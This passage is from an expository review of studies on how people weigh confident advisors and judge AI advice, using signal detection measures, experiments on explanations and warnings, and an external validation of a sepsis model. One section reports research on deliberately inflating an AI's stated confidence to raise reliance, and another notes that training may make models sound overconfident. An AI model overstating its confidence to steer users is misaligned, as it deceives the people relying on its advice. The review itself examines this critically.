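| Right, 30% confident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Both Tenney's group and Sah and colleagues define good calibration as being confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to discrimination. But discrimination can't be measured in an advisor who is always right or always wrong, so these ratings show how people react when an advisor's general level of confidence doesn't match its results. People didn't react to the size of the mismatch. They rated the advisor who was right at 30% confidence highly, though its confidence was 70 points too low, and rated the one who was wrong at 30% far lower, though its confidence was only 30 points too high. They gave higher ratings for accuracy and lower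 ratings for overconfidence, and mostly didn't penalize underconfidence.

Even the punishment affected only the advisor's reputation. Sah and colleagues also measured influence, which is how far people moved from their first guess towards the advisor's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. In the first study, people moved 84% of the way towards the estimates of accurate advisors and 54% of the way towards those of inaccurate ones, and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference.

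The second study, with 377 people, varied access to feedback. Some people got it free, some got none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the advisor | Influence of confident advisors | Influence of unsure advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Without feedback, accurate and inaccurate advisors had nearly the same influence (77% and 79%), so only boldness affected how influential an advisor was.

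Only 35% of people with a confident advisor ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. A confident advisor therefore gains influence and is less likely to face the checks that might take it away. Sah and colleagues point out that political candidates and management consultants are similarly protected, because their predictions are often too vague or too far off to check.

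This also helps explain why the students preferred the overconfident financial advisor even though they saw results. Overconfidence of 15 points over 24 forecasts is much harder to notice than five consecutive mistakes at 95% confidence.

### Learning about an advisor without feedback

People who get no feedback can still compare advice with their own opinions. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) tested how much they can learn that way. In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, a task kept hard enough that they were right about 70% of the time. One of four virtual advisors then gave an opinion, starting with "I'm sure" or "I think", and people could revise their answer. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback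 on individual answers.

Every advisor said "I'm sure" half the time, so none could do better than the others by expressing confidence more often. The type 2 AUCs in the table can be calculated from the counts.

| Advisor's accuracy | Right when "I'm sure" | Right when "I think" | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.92 |
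| 60% | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

Pescetelli and Yeung call the advisors with the higher AUCs "calibrated", but these advisors differ from the others in discrimination. People rated them as more competent and changed their answers more on their advice, and did the same for the more accurate advisors. In the group without feedback, the effects of discrimination and accuracy were both clear for influence but only borderline for the competence ratings. Feedback made no significant difference, though a study with 23 people per group could easily miss a real one.

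How can people learn this without ever seeing a right answer? If a person is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a two-way question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. If two advisors' accuracies differ by Δ, their rates of agreement with a person of accuracy a differ by (2a − 1)Δ, which here is 8 points instead of 20. The difference grows to 18 points on cases where the person has a 95% chance of being right, and disappears on cases where the person is guessing. People judging an advisor should therefore give agreement more weight when they are sure of their own answer, which Pescetelli and Yeung call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The heuristic works only as well as a person's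 confidence discriminates between their own right and wrong answers.

It also depends on the mistakes being unrelated, and their second experiment broke that assumption. The advisors were again right about 80% or 60% of the time, but the researchers separately set how often each agreed with the participant. An inaccurate advisor who often agrees tends to make the same mistakes as the participant. Without feedback, another 23 people rated agreeable advisors as more competent but rated accurate ones no higher. Accuracy still affected their answers somewhat, but less than agreement did. Even people with feedback gave agreeable advisors higher ratings and more influence than their accuracy justified.

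A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, used three advisors who were all right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Participants who received feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor who tended to back their correct answers when they were unsure, which is when support is most informative. Those without feedback preferred the advisor who backed answers they were already sure of, although this preference was statistically clear only against the neutral advisor. If people share a source of error, judging advisors by their agreement with confident answers therefore favours advisors who repeat that error.

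### Correcting for an advisor's habits

An advisor whose stated confidence is always 15 points too low is still useful to anyone who adds the 15 points back. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people make this kind of correction. Sixty people watched two fictional players judge 120 times whether an alien was on the left or the right and mark their confidence on a scale. After each judgment, people saw the alien's true location. Every 30 rounds, they also saw a summary of each player's correct answers and average confidence.

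People then placed 60 bets on the alien's location without seeing the pictures. The two players always disagreed, so people had to choose which one to follow. If one player is calibrated and the other is 15 points underconfident, people should follow the calibrated player only when it leads by more than 15 points in stated confidence. The table compares the lead a player should have needed with the lead at which people switched to following it. A negative lead means that people should have followed, or did follow, the player even when it was less confident.

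| Player followed | Other player | Lead needed in theory | Lead people required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Underconfident, equally accurate | +15 | −3.8 |
| Calibrated | Overconfident, equally accurate | −15 | −0.4 |
| More accurate | Less accurate, equally confident | −15 | −13.2 |

The last row shows that people adjusted almost correctly for a difference in accuracy, so they had been paying attention. They did not do the same for a difference in calibration. When a player was underconfident, they even erred slightly in the wrong direction, and 77% said they would rather work with the calibrated player in future.

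Stanciu and Fiser suggest that a more confident advisor has more influence only if it is also calibrated, since the overconfident player gained no clear advantage. They are cautious because people's choices varied widely in the condition with the overconfident player. The confidence scale also used words instead of numbers, so people may not have interpreted the distances between its points as the researchers intended.

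People also largely ignored the confidence of the player they didn't follow. If two independent, calibrated advisors disagree, one at 80% and the other at 75%, the surer one has only a 57% chance of being right. Participants' confidence tracked that of the player they had chosen, as if the two players had not disagreed.

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence through practice with immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each made 50 judgments about whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and got feedback after each one. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but for some groups the stated percentages were too high, too low or reversed.

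| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Someone who kept accepting every answer that the overconfident AI gave with more than 50% confidence would have been right about 75% of the time, so people had clearly learned to discount its confidence figures. Before they learned this, they believed the figures and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. When the AI's confidence was reversed, 44% of people never really worked that out. Many users therefore can't benefit from an advisor whose type 2 AUC is near 0.

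The advisor's confidence separated right from wrong answers far more widely than any ordinary advisor's would, so each round was unusually instructive. People would presumably take longer to learn from a typical language model, which uses a narrower range of percentages and discriminates less well.

### What readers learn from a language model's words

Chatbots usually express confidence through wording, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers, using two experiments with 301 people in total. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For each of 40 questions, participants read the model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that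 the answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the expected calibration error was much higher for readers' estimates than for the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

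The choice of questions may account for part of the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. But people tend to give round numbers, which produces ties, and the printed formula for the AUC gives no credit for ties. If the analysis followed that formula literally, the readers' AUCs are somewhat too low.

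The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations' stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and length (long, short or a bare sentence). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers understood the wording, and their estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". But their estimates also rose with length, which did not indicate whether an answer was correct. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences.

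Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The result is a simulation from selected trials, because nobody used a model that always worded its answers this way. The simulation is still reasonable, since the researchers had varied the wording independently of the questions.

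Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has a better one or can look for one, and most participants lacked specialist knowledge. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it.

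### Newer models and the taste for assurance

The models in these experiments are several generations old, but the confidence of newer ones is still a limited guide to whether they are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% at an accuracy of 79%, and finds that overconfidence rises on harder questions, as it does in people. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUCs for models' confidence and finds an average of about 0.71. In its simulation of a model with that AUC and a 25% error rate, cutting errors to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers. That share depends heavily on the shape of the ROC curve. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, the same AUC would mean discarding about 94%.

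These figures cover only the information a model has available to convey. Readers may lose more of it, and in a long answer they can lose it in many ways. *U-Lens* (2026) lists hedges, statements of confidence, explanations of uncertainty and notes on which parts may be unreliable, and cites studies in which such expressions changed people's trust, reliance and performance.

Training may have made models sound surer than they are. In a common method, people compare a model's replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Steyvers and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* suggests that a preference for confident replies could have a similar effect. The confidence heuristic would then influence how models give advice as well as how people judge it. Steyvers and colleagues also offer an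 explanation that doesn't involve human preferences: once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people don't use advice as much as they should, an inflated confidence percentage might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using experiments on paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. Participants marked their choice between two answers on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

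| Task | People before advice | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art periods | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Cities | 71% | 77% | 88% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Incomes | 70% | 74% | 78% |

People changed their response only about half the time, and on every task they would have done better by copying the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find the confidence labels that should make final answers most accurate. They adjusted the labels with Platt scaling, keeping both fitted parameters at or above 0 so that the recommendations could not change. The best-fitting values made the advice sound much more confident.

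They then gave new participants either the original or the inflated figures. Inflation raised accuracy, most where the advice was best. Among people in the UK, it added 8.5 percentage points on the art task and 1.7 on the cities task. This is good evidence that people can underuse calibrated advice, but much weaker evidence that inflating confidence improves communication. The advice was more accurate than the average user on all four tasks, so almost anything that pushed people towards it would have helped.

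Advisors C and D show that inflated confidence can help a user who undervalues advice but hurt one who uses it properly. Suppose a user is right half the time alone but ignores any advice below 60%. With C, this user rejects the 40 recommendations labeled 57.5% and gets 77 of 100 decisions right. With D, the user accepts them because they are labeled 85%, and the total rises to 80. But the earlier user, who is right 70% of the time alone and takes the percentages at face value, gets five fewer decisions right with D than with C.

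Some users, however, are more confident in their own answers than in the AI's. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 on average and in the AI's at 3.41, and the gap appeared with every type of uncertainty display. Confidence ratings can't show whether that caution is a mistake, because that depends on whether the user or the AI is right more often.

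Inflating an advisor's confidence also works best when users never learn whether its advice was right. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions. The weight-guessing study found that confident advisors had the most influence under this condition, whether they were right or wrong. Users who see results can learn to discount the advisor's stated confidence, as participants did within 50 rounds in Li and Steyvers's experiment, and the benefit of inflation should then fade. If users see the advisor make confident mistakes, its credibility can fall below that of an advisor that expressed doubt. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time.

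## How well people tell right advice from wrong

The user has to accept or reject each recommendation, whatever confidence the advisor states. This task has the same form as the scan reader's, with right advice in place of malignant lesions and wrong advice in place of benign ones. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The formulas from the scan example give d', which measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong, and the criterion c, which is positive for a user who is reluctant to accept advice.

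Researchers who study people working with AI call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. The rate of either one does not measure judgement by itself, since someone who rejects all advice has no overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but does not meet this definition.

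The signal detection view of this problem comes from Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and ethical guidelines call for people to oversee AI in high-risk uses, and Langer and colleagues argue that this works only if the overseers reliably detect errors. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity (how well they tell errors from correct outputs) from their response bias (how readily they report an error), and expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both. An overseer who starts reporting more errors may therefore have become better at detecting them or only more willing to report them.

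Langer and colleagues treat the error as the signal, so they count rejecting wrong advice as a hit. This reverses the sign of c but leaves d' the same. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and misses.

### Good advisors with poor users, and the reverse

The user's d' is a different quantity from the advisor's discrimination, as four users of the imaginary advisors show.

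| Advisor and user | Advisor's type 2 AUC | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | User's d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with a user who accepts everything | 1.0 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | none |
| A, with a user who checks answers in a textbook | 0.5 | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 2.1 |
| C, with a user who accepts only the 95% label | 0.78 | 57 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 1.6 |
| D, with a user who is right 70% of the time alone and believes the labels | 0.78 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | none |

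B's user makes no use of B's confidence, even though it is perfect. A's user discriminates well without any help from A's confidence. C's user knows nothing about the questions, so all of their discrimination comes from C's confidence. Relabelling D's confidence to match C's would raise the d' of D's user from 0 to 1.6, although the user would have learned nothing. Better calibration in an advisor can therefore look like better judgement in the person advised.

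### When the AI disagrees

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on users' d'. It reanalyses over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The ten datasets cover skin cancer, growths in colonoscopy videos, the tone of beer and book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. On average, the AI was right 77% of the time.

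People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

d' = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

A d' of 0.43 is weak discrimination. If the usual normal distributions apply, a piece of right advice seems more convincing than a piece of wrong advice only about 62% of the time. The positive c means people leaned clearly against changing their minds. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice, so the 80% rate is little evidence of vigilance.

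All ten tasks had two possible answers, so when a person and the AI disagreed, one was right and the other was wrong. To tell right advice from wrong, people therefore had to judge whether their own answer was wrong, with any help from the AI's stated confidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 for people's confidence in their own answers, which correspond to a separation of 0.74 to 0.95. The separation for advice should be somewhat lower, because disagreements probably involve harder cases.

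The pooled rates are approximate. In four of the datasets, nobody answered both before and after getting advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred adoption by comparing people who got advice with people who didn't. They also set adoption to zero where the advised group had moved away from the AI's advice.

To connect these rates with results, let u be the user's accuracy alone, θ the AI's accuracy, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. If users never change an answer that the AI shares, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's,

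accuracy with advice = uθ + u(1 − θ)(1 − F) + (1 − u)θH

The terms cover cases where the user and the AI are both right, where only the user is right and rejects the advice, and where only the AI is right and the user adopts its answer.

### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues compare advice with a method they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. With equally accurate people and unrelated mistakes,

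accuracy with tie-breaking = uθ + u(1 − θ)u + (1 − u)θu

This is the earlier formula with H = u and F = 1 − u. The method relies on skill at the task instead of skill at judging advice. A tie-breaker who is right 69% of the time would in theory perform like a user with a d' of 0.99 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice.

Real tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. People tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. The next table applies the pooled rates to 100 typical cases.

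| | Cases | Right with advice | Right with tie-breaking | Right if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 77 |

Tie-breaking scores 3.5 points higher than advice and matches the AI alone. The tie-breakers' rates give a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31, so they told right AI answers from wrong ones only slightly better than advised users did. They sided with the AI far more often than advised users, which helps because the AI is right in 21 of the 34 disagreements. An advised user who kept a d' of 0.43 but moved to the best criterion would get about 77.5 cases right without a second person.

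Berger and colleagues blame both weak discrimination and too little use of advice for advised users' poor results. Judging from the pooled rates, most of the gap to tie-breaking seems to come from too little use, but this varies by dataset. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting more advice would have been enough to close the gap. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's criterion was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have closed it.

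Tie-breaking beat advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled gain is 4.45 points, but well over half the cases are rearrest predictions, where the gain was 5.8. The plain average of the ten gains is 3.4 points, and in four datasets the margin of error includes zero.

The method needs a second person to break the tie in 20% to 49% of cases, or about 34 extra judgements per hundred. Its benefit depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the top third than with AI advice. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, people at every level did slightly worse than with AI advice.

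Berger and colleagues also tested tie-breaking against 16 versions of AI support that came with explanations or similar aids. Tie-breaking did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three. Three of the 11 barely test advice, because people in those groups saw highlighted words or examples but never the AI's answer. The three that beat tie-breaking were all on the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker was right 51% of the time, close to chance. The largest gap, 6 points, was with people who saw the AI's answer along with its accuracy.

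The tie-breaking method was more accurate overall than advised users because the AI was usually right. But when the AI was wrong, the method was right about 12 points less often than those users were. If accepting a wrong AI answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in a safety check, the users who stubbornly kept their own answers would be the better safeguard.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

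Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger warning in four experiments with 131 people at Paderborn University and online. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then repeated it at least a day later with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

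The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 pictures. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. Both groups learned beforehand that the AI was good but could make mistakes. The sceptical group also read that some errors would be obvious to people, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

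Peters and Scharlau calculated d' for the task itself, such as telling photographs from generated pictures, with and without advice. With advice, d' rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The margins of error overlap widely, so the evidence that the warning did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. One of the four experiments, which used shapes in the laboratory, did show a benefit from the warning.

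Their Bayesian analysis treats each person's d' as a draw from a group distribution and tracks the uncertainty in every estimate. This matters because wrong advice was much rarer than right advice. They could then split the warning's effect into two parts.

| Change in task d' compared with no advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
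| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group gained less from right advice, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. It may also have lost a little less to wrong advice, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The warning therefore slightly increased underreliance without clearly reducing overreliance.

When the advice contradicted a person's answer from the first session, both groups gave the advised answer in about 74% of cases if it was right and 34% or 35% if it was wrong. The users' own detection measures were therefore nearly the same in both groups, with a d' of about 1.05 and a c of about −0.12. Compared with Berger's figures, these overstate how well users told right advice from wrong, because people judged each picture afresh at least a day later, and some would have changed their answers without any advice.

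People noticed the bad advice. Their stated trust fell and their stated distrust rose, though only after accuracy had dropped below 75%, and neither recovered when the advice improved. Yet they performed the same in the last three blocks as in the first three. Those who trusted the AI more gained more from right advice and lost more to wrong advice, as expected if trust shifts the criterion. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the same pattern among dermatologists, with those who trusted the AI more adopting more of its right advice and resisting less of its wrong advice.

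A warning that is the same for every case doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so it can improve discrimination only by getting people to check. Otherwise, it can only move the criterion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several measures, including attaching the same disclaimer to all of a language model's advice and highlighting uncertain words. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, such measures reduced overreliance but did not make reliance more appropriate.

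Moving the criterion can still help if it starts in the wrong place. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had people read transcripts of a television game show and pick which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's pick and could switch. When the AI was right only 20% of the time and people weren't told this, they ended up less accurate than they had been alone. Disclosing the AI's accuracy prevented this. When the AI was right 60% of the time, disclosure made little difference because people already expected about that level of accuracy. People can use a single accuracy figure to decide how much to rely on an AI overall, but not to identify which of its picks are wrong.

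### What explanations change

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people spot its errors. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical details. Some people saw only its overall verdict, and others also saw a separate verdict based on each source, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose cars so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

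| What people saw | Final accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 56% | 0.30 | −0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 64% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Accuracy rose by five points from the plainest display to the richest, reaching 66.9%. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d') barely changed, and with only 240 judgements of wrong advice in each group, the differences in d' could easily be chance. Most of the rise in accuracy can be explained by the criterion, which moved steadily towards acceptance. With d' held at 0.30, that shift alone would have raised accuracy to about 65.6%. Accepting every verdict would have given 75% accuracy.

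The gain depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that was right half the time, the richest display would raise accuracy by less than one point. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, the same display would lower accuracy by more than three points.

People accepted the advice more often when the separate verdicts agreed, although by design the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When the verdicts conflicted, people made no use of the conflict. The experiment shows that people find agreement persuasive, but it doesn't show that this is a mistake in ordinary use, where agreement between sources might well be a sign of accuracy.

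Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve, and asked whether the AI's answer was right. They made half of the AI's answers wrong so that participants could not do well by accepting every answer.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
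| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Measured by d', people who read the model's full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who read arguments for and against, and both groups reached 60.4% accuracy. This does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments for and against improved that ability. The two groups differed in their criterion. With two-sided arguments, it stayed the same as with no explanation, so people accepted fewer wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, even the difference between d' values of 0.16 and 0.57 could be chance.

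In other experiments, too, explanations did not reliably raise d'. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people followed right advice more than wrong advice, but the type of explanation made no difference to either. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) liked the explanations and looked at them, but accepted the same amount of advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one 73% of the time. Written explanations also seemed to convince these people most when the AI was right. Berger and colleagues also found no consistent change in d' or c when AI advice came with explanations.

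AI help can also move a user's type 1 criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say "yes" than people without AI. Their c was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when the recommendations came with explanations, while d' and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people without AI. People who knew more about the task had a higher d' but were just as susceptible to the shift. In a criminal investigation, the setting that inspired the task, such a shift would mean more false accusations.

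Expertise may still protect against wrong advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites studies in which experts and confident users followed incorrect recommendations less often. That alone does not show that they discriminate better, because someone who accepts less advice of every kind also accepts less wrong advice.

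### Agreement that owes nothing to the advice

People often give the same answer as an AI because they had already reached that answer themselves. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people's first answers matched the AI's 89% of the time when it was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong. Counting these matches as acceptance would give people a d' of 1.9 before they had seen any advice. They agreed with right advice more often when it appeared alongside the faces than when it came after a first answer, but adjusting for prior agreement reversed this difference.

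The Paderborn experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. People's first-session answers matched 66% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice they would later receive. This gives a d' of 0.86, which measures only their skill at the task. Mishra's participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's, and Palod's gave one only if they said they knew the answer immediately, so the d' values in both experiments also include some of people's own skill. Comparisons between their groups are still fair because participants were randomly assigned to displays.

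Looking only at disagreements removes this problem but makes the quality of the advice depend on the user's ability. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes an extreme case, an experiment in which the AI always recommended the option the person had not chosen. Its advice was right whenever the person had been wrong, so less able people received better advice. The paper acknowledges that this design can't show whether people adjust to an AI's accuracy.

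Measuring d' only on disagreements also leaves out the mistakes that people and AI share, so a user can have an excellent d' and still accept all of those mistakes. Of every 23 wrong AI answers in the pooled rates from Berger and colleagues, about 10 matched the person's own first answer. If the mistakes had been unrelated, about seven would have matched. Bhattacharya and colleagues saw a similar overlap. People working alone did worse than random guessing on the set of transcripts where GPT-4 had mostly picked the wrong contestant.

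## Testing an advisory system before relying on it

A hospital or firm choosing an AI advisor usually starts with the developer's figures, but it needs results for its own cases and staff. Medicine offers the best template for such a test, because medical researchers have long reported both discrimination and calibration. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, define discrimination as how well a model's predictions separate people with the outcome from people without it. This is a type 1 measure, and the buyer of an advisor also needs type 2 results.

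### Fix the decision and the costs

Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration don't by themselves justify using a model. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, its ROC area would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for extensive surgery. They recommend reporting the ROC area, a calibration plot, the spread of probabilities in patients with and without the disease, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. For N patients and a threshold t,

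net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)] / N

At a threshold of 10%, each needless operation counts one ninth as much as a cancer found. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer.

| Model | Cancers operated on | Benign tumours operated on | Right decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95 | 205 | 79% | 0.072 |
| Sparing | 60 | 20 | 94% | 0.058 |

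The sparing model makes more correct decisions, but the cautious one has a higher net benefit. Operating on everyone or on no one would have a net benefit of 0.

The same calculation works for accepting advice. If acting on a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, accepting C's 60 recommendations at 95% is worth 57 − 9 × 3 = 30 units. Accepting all 100 is worth 80 − 9 × 20 = −100. The buyer should agree on how to weigh harm against benefit before seeing any results, because they may be tempted to pick whichever cut-off makes the system look best.

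### Collect cases like those to come

Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, has a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported ROC areas of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan test found an area of 0.63 and poor calibration.

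At the study's cut-off, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right. Treated as yes-or-no advice, the model was right in 80% of stays, whereas a system that never raised an alert would have been right in 93%.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic's analysis measured something less useful to a hospital, though Singh doesn't call it wrong.

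A test should count only advice that arrives in time to affect a decision. Otherwise, a model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports a later study in which the same model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognized the illness, the area fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

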